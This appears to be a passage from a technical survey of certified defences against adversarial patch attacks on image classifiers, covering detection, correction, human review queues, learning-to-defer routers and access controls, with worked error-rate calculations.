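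In the original algorithm, step 2 examined only the views that disagreed with the majority. If the view through *M* agreed with the majority, the algorithm skipped it and could end at step 3 with the right label. This was harmless when step 3 issued no warning. If step 3 does issue a warning, the defence has to examine every view so that no patched version of a certified image triggers the warning.

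If the predictions on a clean image agree under every pair of masks, a detector could also catch any two patches, because some pair of masks hides both. The same property therefore certifies the correction of one patch or the detection of two. This is the factor of two that Tramèr proved for small changes. His theorem fails for patches measured by area, but it holds if the distance is the number of patches, which, unlike area, obeys the triangle inequality.

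### The right label without a warning

PatchCensor, a detector, warns whenever the predictions on masked views of an image disagree, and PatchCleanser, a corrector, makes its corrections in exactly those cases. A defence that ran both would therefore flag the inputs it had just repaired. An attacker who could not change the final answer could still force a flag with any patch that changed the prediction on a few masked views.

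Unwavering certification guarantees that every patched version of an image gets the original label and raises no warning, so an attacker cannot use that image to burden reviewers. CrossCert provides this guarantee by running the revised PatchCleanser next to a voting defence. It outputs PatchCleanser's label, and warns if the two labels differ or if PatchCleanser reaches step 3. An image is certified as unwavering if both defences certify recovery and agree on its label. CrossCert also certifies detection, which requires only that no patch position lets an attacker push both defences to the same wrong label without a warning.

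The table gives the rates from Zhou and colleagues' tests with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of tiles.

| Images and patch size | Correct on clean images | Certified detection | Certified recovery | Unwavering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 81.73% | 67.84% | 61.86% | 44.68% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 81.79% | 63.15% | 57.83% | 39.52% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 81.55% | 59.51% | 54.63% | 35.48% |
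| CIFAR-100, 0.4% | 92.79% | 84.01% | 78.40% | 52.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 92.48% | 73.18% | 68.57% | 39.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 98.97% | 96.14% | 94.03% | 78.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.70% | 91.57% | 88.71% | 67.73% |

The unwavering rate is 15 to 30 percentage points below the recovery rate because the weaker voting defence must also certify the image. The gap was much wider with ResNet, an older type of network. On CIFAR-100 with 0.4% patches, the recovery rate was 66.94% and the unwavering rate was 14.29%.

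It is debatable whether the second defence is worth this loss. By the proof above, the revised PatchCleanser on its own never warns about a patched version of an image it certifies. Its unwavering rate therefore equals its recovery rate, which is 61.86% for ImageNet with 1% patches. In the same setting, the voting defence raises certified detection by 6 points but lowers the unwavering rate by 17. An operator who worries more about misses than needless flags may accept this, but one with few reviewers would do better with PatchCleanser alone.

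### Higher detection rates and what they cost

HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the highest recent detection rates. PatchCensor cannot certify a clean image if even one masked view gets a wrong label, because an attacker could place the patch under that mask and make all the other views agree with the error. HiCert certifies such an image if every wrongly labelled view has a confidence below a threshold τ. In use, it warns if any view's label differs from the full image's or any view's confidence is below τ. When a certified image is attacked, the view that masks the patch has either the correct label, which differs from the attacker's, or a confidence below τ, so HiCert warns in both cases.

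The table shows the results on ImageNet with 2% patches. The underlying model was right on 82.5% of clean images.

| Warning rule | Certified detection | False alarms, of clean images the model gets right | No warning, of clean images the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement (PatchCensor, ViP) | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 6.1% |
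| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 1.3% |

At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every image that the model classifies correctly, but it also warns about roughly 57% of clean photographs. At τ = 1 it would certify every image and warn about every image, so a certified detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Some of the extra warnings are useful because they catch mistakes that the model makes without any attack.

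Images without a certificate are often vulnerable in practice. In the HiCert experiments, an actual attack with 2% patches succeeded on almost all the ImageNet images that the simple disagreement rule could not certify, and on more than a quarter of such traffic-sign images.

### Recovery rates in 2025 and 2026

Recovery rates on ImageNet have risen less. The October 2026 MRCert paper uses PatchCURE as its leading example of masking-based recovery. PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser, certified 63.5% of ImageNet images against patches 16 pixels wide (about 0.5% of the picture) and 53.4% against patches 32 pixels wide (about 2%). On CIFAR-10, it certified 90.0% and 80.9%.

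*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher 75.5% for ImageNet at 2%, using one round of masking. Its grid covers each patch position with *k* masks. If the masked views disagree, the defence outputs a label that appears exactly *k* times, on the reasoning that *k* views hide the patch. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that this label is the original one. An attacker who controls the other views might get exactly *k* of them to agree on a wrong label.

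The dog and cat example also shows that agreement under single masks is not enough for recovery. The 75.5% figure is close to ViP's detection rate and is not reliable as a recovery rate. The same paper reports a better-supported figure of 64.9%, for a vision transformer trained on partly hidden images and defended by double masking. Lyu and colleagues also found that PatchCleanser lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.8% to 83.9%. It therefore seems to introduce few errors on clean images, or at least to fix nearly as many as it introduces.

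Traffic signs are a harder case. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of the signs with a small network and 4.8% with a larger one, although both networks classified at least 97.9% of clean signs correctly. A mask has to be bigger than the patch it hides, and here one mask could cover most of a sign's central symbol. Masks at the border raised the small network's error rate to about 3%, but the four central masks raised it to between 50% and 59%. With that network, PatchCleanser could certify none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same once the digits are covered.

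Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs hidden by random pairs of the defence's masks, with extra weight on the centre. The certified share rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. The proof still holds because it makes no assumption about how the network was trained. With the defence running, the larger network's accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

They also attacked the signs with actual adversarial patches, designed against the undefended network. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser lowered the larger network's accuracy on these signs from 76.6% to 74.6%. With the new training, the defended network classified 85.7% of them correctly. The test used 2,000 signs and one training run per setting, and all the patches were digital, so the figures may shift. The reason for the original failure is still clear enough, and it probably applies wherever a small detail decides the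 class.

### A certificate for the image at hand

All these certificates apply to clean test images. An operator who receives an image does not know whether it already contains a patch, and PatchCleanser's test cannot certify a patched image that has fooled the model. The model labels the view that hides the patch differently from the full image, so the image fails the test even when step 2 has found the right correction.

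MRCert looks for a masked view of the received image whose label stays the same under any three further masks. If there is one, no additional patch anywhere on the received image can change the defence's output. The clean original differs from the received image by a single patch, so the corrected label is the one the defence would have given the original. That label can still be wrong, because the defence mislabels about 19% of ImageNet images even without an attack.

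Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random ImageNet images. Among the patched images that fooled the model, MRCert recovered the original label with a certificate for 35.1% when the patches were 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when they were 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE could certify none of them. The extra masks reduced ordinary certified recovery from 63.5% to 57.8% for the smaller patches and from 53.4% to 39.5% for the larger ones.

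A certificate of this kind could replace the trust threshold in a defence with two gates. The defence would output certified corrections automatically and flag the rest. On these figures, a person would have to review about two thirds to three quarters of the successful attacks. Slow certification is another obstacle, since the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each.

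### Attacks outside the proof

The designer has to choose in advance the largest patch size to defend against. If no mask covers the whole patch, every masked view contains part of it and the guarantee no longer holds, though the defence may still work. Bigger masks cover bigger patches but hide more of the picture, so every certified rate in the CrossCert table falls as the patch grows. A round or irregular patch is also covered as long as it fits inside the assumed square.

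A proof that assumes one patch also fails if the attacker adds a second. A defence can certify recovery from two patches only if the model still predicts the original label under every combination of four masks. In the MRCert tests, 38.7% of ImageNet images met this condition for patches 16 pixels wide, but only 15.6% did for patches 32 pixels wide. Neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence in that study could certify any image against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

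If a patch is large enough to cover the object, the mask that removes the patch also hides the object, so the clean image will normally fail the test and get no certificate. If an attacker combines a patch with faint noise over the rest of the image, no mask can remove all of the attacker's changes, so none of these proofs applies.

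## Human review and the error rates of the whole system

If attacks are rare, a defence can make a system less accurate even if its detector and corrector both work fairly well. Suppose 100,000 inputs reach a classifier and 1% of them are successful adversarial examples. The detector flags 5% of clean inputs and 39% of attacks, roughly what Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured for their verifier on CIFAR-10 when attackers targeted it directly. It therefore flags 4,950 of the 99,000 clean inputs and 390 of the 1,000 attacked ones. Only about 7% of the flagged inputs are attacks, and the detector misses the other 610 attacks.

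### Three policies for the marked inputs

To keep the count simple, assume that the classifier labels every clean input correctly. If the defence does nothing, the system makes 1,000 errors, one for each attack. Assume that the corrector restores the original label of 95% of the attacked inputs it receives, and that reviewers correctly label 95% of the inputs they see.

The first policy is to correct every marked input. A corrector that always changes the label, like the one by Morimoto and colleagues, gives a wrong label to all 4,950 clean inputs that the detector marks. With about 20 failed corrections and the 610 misses, the total is about 5,580 errors, more than five times as many as with no defence.

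Flagging every marked input requires 5,340 reviews. The reviewers get 267 of them wrong, which brings the system's total to 877 errors. That is 123 fewer than with no defence, or about 43 reviews for each error prevented.

The third policy, selective correction, applies only the corrections that a check accepts and sends the rest to reviewers. If the check accepts 80% of right corrections and 10% of wrong ones, the policy works badly with a corrector that always changes the label, because only about 370 of its 5,340 proposals are right. A corrector that can also return the classifier's own label, such as a vote among reworded texts, can clear false alarms. If it proposes the right label for 95% of both clean and attacked marked inputs, selective correction with the same check gives the fewest errors.

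| Policy | Wrong automatic labels on marked inputs | Reviews | Reviewers' errors | All errors, with unmarked attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 390 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Correct all, always changing the label | 4,970 | 0 | 0 | 5,580 |
| Flag all | 0 | 5,340 | 267 | 877 |
| Correct selectively, always changing the label | 497 | 4,547 | 227 | 1,334 |
| Correct selectively, able to confirm the label | 27 | 1,255 | 63 | 700 |

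The corrector's 95% accuracy in the last row is optimistic for clean inputs. If it were 83% on those inputs, about what Dong and colleagues' vote achieved on falsely marked news texts, the last policy would make about 780 errors and need 1,670 reviews, which is still better than flagging everything. If the corrector also restored only half of the attacked inputs instead of 95%, errors would rise only to about 800. The corrector's accuracy on clean inputs matters more here than its success against attacks because 93% of the marked inputs are clean. An adaptive attacker could do more damage by causing wrong corrections that pass the check.

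A corrector can clear false alarms only if it has evidence the detector lacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, for example, would rarely confirm a label it had just marked as suspicious.

### When correcting everything pays

Let π be the share of inputs that are successful attacks, *f* the false alarm rate, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *r* the correction accuracy on those attacks. For each input that arrives, correcting everything the detector marks removes *d* × *r* × π errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − π). It therefore beats doing nothing when

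π > *f* / (*f* + *d* × *r*).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.39 × 0.95), or 11.9%. Correction therefore does more good than harm only if attacks make up more than about 12% of all inputs. At that share, just over half of the marked inputs are attacks. Even a perfect corrector would lower the break-even share only to 11.4%, because nearly all the harm comes from false alarms.

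Two of the simplifications may make correction look worse than it is. Real classifiers also mislabel some clean inputs, and a detector probably marks a disproportionate number of these. If the classifier had already mislabelled a fifth of the marked clean inputs, changing their labels would do no further harm, and the break-even share would fall to 9.7%. The formula also gives all errors equal weight. If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as a wrong correction, the break-even share would be 1.3%, still slightly above the 1% in this example.

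### Stricter thresholds and better detectors

The same verifier catches more attacks per false alarm with a stricter threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 21.5% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, just over half as many as at 5%. The table applies several measured rates to the same 100,000 inputs.

| Detector and attack | Clean inputs marked | Attacks caught | Attacks among marked inputs | Break-even attack share for correcting all |
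|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, 5% false alarms | 4,950 | 390 | 7% | 11.9% |
| Verifier, 1% false alarms | 990 | 215 | 18% | 4.7% |
| Verifier, 5% false alarms, Euclidean attack | 4,950 | 27 | 0.5% | 66% |
| *VoteAlign*, attacks not aimed at it | 27 | 995 | 97% | 0.03% |

The stricter threshold also works better under the policy of flagging everything. It lets more attacks through, but it needs 1,205 reviews instead of 5,340 and leaves 845 errors instead of 877. With the looser threshold, reviewers who are right 95% of the time make enough mistakes on the extra false alarms to outweigh the additional attacks caught. It would leave fewer errors only if their accuracy exceeded about 96%.

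The last row is a best case. *VoteAlign* raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal inputs and caught at least 99.48% of attacks in each of five configurations. At those rates, correcting everything would leave about 80 of the original 1,000 errors. But the comparison used the same attacks against eight detectors, so the attacks were not tailored to *VoteAlign*, and its rates are weak evidence of how it would perform against an informed attacker.

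On the other two image collections, the verifier caught 42% and 47% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. This changes the results little, and the share of inputs that are attacks matters much more. The next table uses the original detector again, with 95% accuracy for both the corrector and the reviewers.

| Assumed attack share | Errors, keep all | Errors, correct all | Errors, flag all |
|---|---|---|---|
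| 0.1% | 100 | 5,058 | 313 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5,580 | 877 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,795 | 6,520 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 22,385 | 19,060 |

At 0.1%, even human review triples the number of errors. The reviewers see about 5,000 clean inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly and mislabel 5% of them, while the detector sends them only 39 attacks.

### How accurate reviewers have to be

In the original example, 92.7% of the marked inputs are clean, and the classifier labels these correctly. Reviewers who replace its labels with their own must therefore be right more than 92.7% of the time to reduce errors. If they are right 90% of the time, the system makes 1,144 errors, more than it would without reviewers. In general, flagging every marked input reduces errors only if the reviewers' error rate is below the share of attacks among those inputs.

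Reviewers are probably less accurate on attacked inputs than on clean ones. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, raters recognised about 64% of the attacked images that had fooled a hardened classifier. At that rate, reviewers would fix 250 of the 390 attacks, and could mislabel at most 5% of the clean inputs before they introduced more errors than they fixed. Reviewers with a long queue of mostly clean images would have less time than those raters and would not know which images had been attacked, but images altered to fool ordinary classifiers tend to be easier for people to label correctly.

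Recent research on when to involve people mostly makes assumptions about how well reviewers perform. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) treats experts as always right. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) assigns a fixed penalty to each unanswered case. Neither study measured reviewer performance, so the 95% used here is a placeholder that an operator should replace with a measurement from its own queue.

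Self-driving cars provide some practical evidence, though it concerns driving advice rather than adversarial examples. Remote staff advise a car when it is unsure what to do. Senator Markey's office questioned seven US operators in 2026 and reports that all of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice from these staff. A federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim. If a car can't reliably reject bad advice, reviewers' mistakes add to the errors of the whole system.

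### Learning to defer

The systems described so far send every marked input to the same group of reviewers. In learning to defer, a model called a router sends each input to the expert with the lowest predicted cost. The experts may be people, other models or the original classifier. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) defines an expert's cost as the loss from its errors plus a fee for consulting it.

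Suppose the classifier is free to use and has a 12% chance of being wrong about an input. A general reviewer has a 5% chance of being wrong and charges 4% of the cost of an error, while a specialist has a 1% chance and charges 10%. Adding each fee to the chance of error gives expected costs of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.11 times the cost of an error, so the input should go to the general reviewer. Chow's rule is the special case with one classifier and one reviewer.

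In the 2026 paper, the router can also acquire extra information for an expert, which is worthwhile only if it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than it costs. This information might be the label that the corrector proposed but the trust check rejected. Suppose showing the label cut the general reviewer's error rate from 5% to 3%, at a cost equivalent to one percentage point of error. The defence should then show it, but not if it led reviewers to accept wrong labels.

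The router is usually a neural network that reads the same input as the classifier, so an attacker can try to mislead the router too. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, tested two kinds of attack on routers. One sends cases to any expert other than the best one. The other sends them to an expert the attacker chooses, which could overload that expert or, if experts are paid per case, earn money for an accomplice.

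The CIFAR-100 test combined a classifier that was right 61.0% of the time with three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on the classes it knew and guessed at random on the others. The first expert knew 58 of the hundred classes, the second knew 47, and the third knew five. Attacks could change pixels by up to 8/255. The table compares an existing deferral method with SARD, the paper's own method.

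| Input | Existing method | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attacked, to cause any wrong routing | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Steered to expert 1, who is right 53.9% of the time | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Steered to expert 2, right 45.1% of the time | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Steered to expert 3, right 5.8% of the time | 13.4% | 64.8% |

When the attack steered cases to expert 1 or 2, the existing system's accuracy was almost the same as that expert's, so the attacker must have controlled nearly all the routing. When the attacker chose the weak third expert, most cases apparently went there too.

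SARD trains the router with a penalty on how much its relative preferences among experts change when the input changes slightly. This lowers accuracy on clean images by almost six points but makes the router much harder to steer. But under the attack that causes any wrong routing, SARD reaches only 49.8%, well below the 61.0% that the classifier would reach if the system never deferred. This comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because the experiment attacked only the router and evaluated the classifier and experts on clean inputs.

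SARD's theoretical guarantees cover how well its training objective approximates the ideal one, not whether its decisions are correct under every attack, and the test used one standard attack method. In a second test, on finding objects in photographs, the experts were neural networks trained on animals or vehicles. An attack reduced the existing method's score from 44.4 to 9.7, but SARD's only from 43.9 to 39.0. No people took part in either test, and neither test modelled a real reviewer, who would see the altered image and have a backlog.

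### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can also waste reviewers' time by making the detector flag inputs that the classifier labels correctly. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) tested this on three detectors for adversarial text, using news articles and film reviews. The altered texts reduced the detectors' accuracy by 20 to 71 points on average, depending on the detector and dataset, while the classifiers stayed as accurate as before or improved. In one of the worst cases, a detector's false alarm rate on film reviews rose from about 14% to 91%.

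Rusert worries that moderators will lose trust in a detector that keeps raising alarms about correct labels, and that a company might then abandon it. The consequences are worse if the defence corrects automatically. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 texts that the classifier labels correctly, and the detector flags 900 of them. Human reviewers would do 900 needless reviews, whereas a corrector that always changes the label would produce 900 wrong answers, giving the attacker those errors without having to fool the classifier.

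Rusert also proposes a simple defence that checks the classifier's confidence and needs no retraining. It brought the detectors' accuracy back up to as much as 80%. But if it works by discounting alarms when the classifier is confident, it would also tend to miss adversarial examples that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Rusert's attack was also not designed to evade the check.

### When the queue fills up

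Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, but a review is more burdensome when others are already waiting. In Saketos and colleagues' setup, a language model either answers a question or defers it to a queue of limited length. The model's confidence might be measured, for example, by how many of its repeated answers agree. There is a penalty for each deferral, for each wrong answer, and for each time step a question waits.

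The best policy defers a question when the expected cost of answering it wrongly exceeds the expert's fee plus the cost of the delay it causes. Suppose experts finish one question per time step with probability μ, and no other questions arrive. Adding a question to a queue of *b* then raises the expected waiting cost by *h* × (*b* + 1)/μ, where *h* is the cost of one question waiting for one step. For example, suppose a wrong answer costs 1, the fee is 0.03, *h* is 0.005 and μ is 0.5. A deferral then costs 0.04 when the queue is empty and 0.24 when 20 questions are waiting. An answer that is 90% likely to be right has an expected cost of 0.1, so the question should go to an expert when the queue is empty, but the answer should go straight to the user when 20 questions are waiting.

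When the queue is full, the system can't defer even very doubtful answers. An attacker who can easily raise alarms could therefore fill the queue and reduce the scrutiny of later inputs. Saketos and colleagues assume that questions arrive at random from a fixed source, so their performance guarantees don't cover such an attacker. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies a related problem, in which each expert has a separate long-run limit and the system has to learn what each one is good at.

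Review queues also give a biased picture of the classifier's accuracy. The system learns the right answer to a question only after it defers the question and an expert deals with it. If it becomes too confident about one type of question, it stops deferring that type and no longer receives the answers that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using a cautious estimate of its own accuracy until it has enough reviewed cases. In a defence against adversarial examples, the review queue can reveal the false alarm rate but not the miss rate, because missed attacks never reach it.

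Human reviewers can fall behind when many flags arrive at once, as happened at Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

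Average staffing figures would not have revealed the problem. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At more than 400,000 rides a week, that comes to less than two minutes of staff time per ride, which is plenty if few rides need help. Outsiders cannot check whether few do, because none of the seven operators disclosed how often their staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). During the power cut, each car's request for help was reasonable, but all the requests had the same cause. A single attack that works on many cars or cameras could create a similar spike in requests.

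A defence therefore needs a fallback for cases that nobody can review in time. Self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help, which is safe for one car on a quiet street but not for dozens in heavy traffic. They may also be unable to ask. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and paused the service. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions without working traffic lights more decisively, which reduces the need for review.

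In the worked example, the classifier's original label is right for 93% of the marked inputs, and a corrector that always changes the label is right for 7%. This suggests that a system that must output some label should usually keep the original one when no reviewer is free. The exception is when acting on an attacker's label would do so much harm that it is better to do nothing, as with a large payment that can wait until morning.

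### Whether flagging deters attackers

Alkarmi and colleagues ask how attackers respond if a system can decline to answer. In their model, the operator first announces its rules. Applicants then decide whether to alter what the system sees to win approval, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. They cannot change whether they actually qualify.

The first result is that the option to abstain never leaves the operator worse off, provided the operator uses it optimally. This is because one permitted rule is never to abstain, so the best rule must be at least as good as that one. The proof assumes that the operator can predict how applicants will respond.

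The second result is that abstaining can deter cheating. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, those above zero are qualified, and no applicant finds it worthwhile to change a score by more than 1. If the system always answers, unqualified applicants between −1 and 0 raise their scores to zero, and the system wrongly approves a quarter of all applicants. If it abstains on every score within 1 of zero, those applicants would have to raise their scores by more than 1 to be approved, so they stop cheating. If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.3, the operator's average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

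The deterrent leaves a quarter of all applicants without an automatic answer. Another quarter, who are qualified but score between 0 and 1, have to exaggerate to avoid being held for review. When changes are easy to make, abstention can even increase the average amount of cheating. If the largest worthwhile change is 3, the best rule halves the share of applicants who cheat successfully, from 50% to 25%. But those who still cheat have to make much bigger changes, so the total change by unqualified applicants, divided by the number of all applicants, rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The operator's loss still falls, from 0.5 to 0.325.

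This evidence comes from a one-dimensional model and a simulation. It seems most relevant to attacks that take substantial effort, such as forging documents or rewriting malware so that it still runs. Changing the pixels of a digital image takes almost no effort once the attacker has the software, and abstention deters such low-effort attacks least. Applicants in the model also gain nothing from being flagged, whereas an attacker who wants to overload reviewers does, and flagging a wider range of inputs would help that attacker.

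### Measures outside the model

Some operators may do better by making attacks rarer than by handling them well. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't immediately need a hardened model. They compare an ordinary model, which they assume every attack fools, with a hardened one that is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones. If all errors are equally bad, the hardened model is worth using only if the accuracy lost by hardening is less than the ordinary model's accuracy on clean inputs multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacked. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on clean inputs and 1% of inputs are attacked, the hardened version must be more than 94.05% accurate.

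That assumption favours hardened models. The leading one for CIFAR-10 still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, and it makes fewer errors than the best ordinary model only if more than about 7% of inputs are attacked. But a hardened model can still be the better choice below that threshold if errors caused by attacks are more harmful than ordinary ones. In the example with 95% accuracy, if they are ten times as harmful, the hardened model could be almost nine percentage points less accurate and still do no more total harm than the ordinary model.

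Raff and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the attack share:

- Require a credit card or a cryptographic key before anyone can submit inputs.
- Add hand-written rules that an attacker would also have to satisfy.
- Retrain the model regularly, so that an attack prepared against the old version may stop working.

One case Raff and colleagues discuss is a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. The attackers animated stolen photographs and obtained $77 million. The researchers recommend registering people in person and issuing them with keys, which would have made the face recogniser's weaknesses matter much less.

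In the worked example, cutting the attack share from 1% to 0.1% would prevent 900 errors per 100,000 inputs, compared with 123 for flagging everything the detector marks. Access controls also turn away some legitimate users, which this comparison doesn't count. Raff and colleagues rated the likelihood of different attacks largely on their own judgement, and an operator may not know its attack share.

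One way to estimate the share of inputs that are attacks is to label a random sample carefully. If 300 randomly chosen inputs contain no attack, the share is below 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 without an attack would put it below 0.1%. Unlike the review queue, a random sample can include attacks that the detector missed, though the people labelling it still have to recognise them. The estimate also goes out of date if attackers change their behaviour.

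Raff and colleagues recommend hardened models for governments and banks, and for companies whose models other firms build into their products. They also recommend hardening antivirus software, because anyone can buy a copy and study it at home, where access controls and random audits do not apply.
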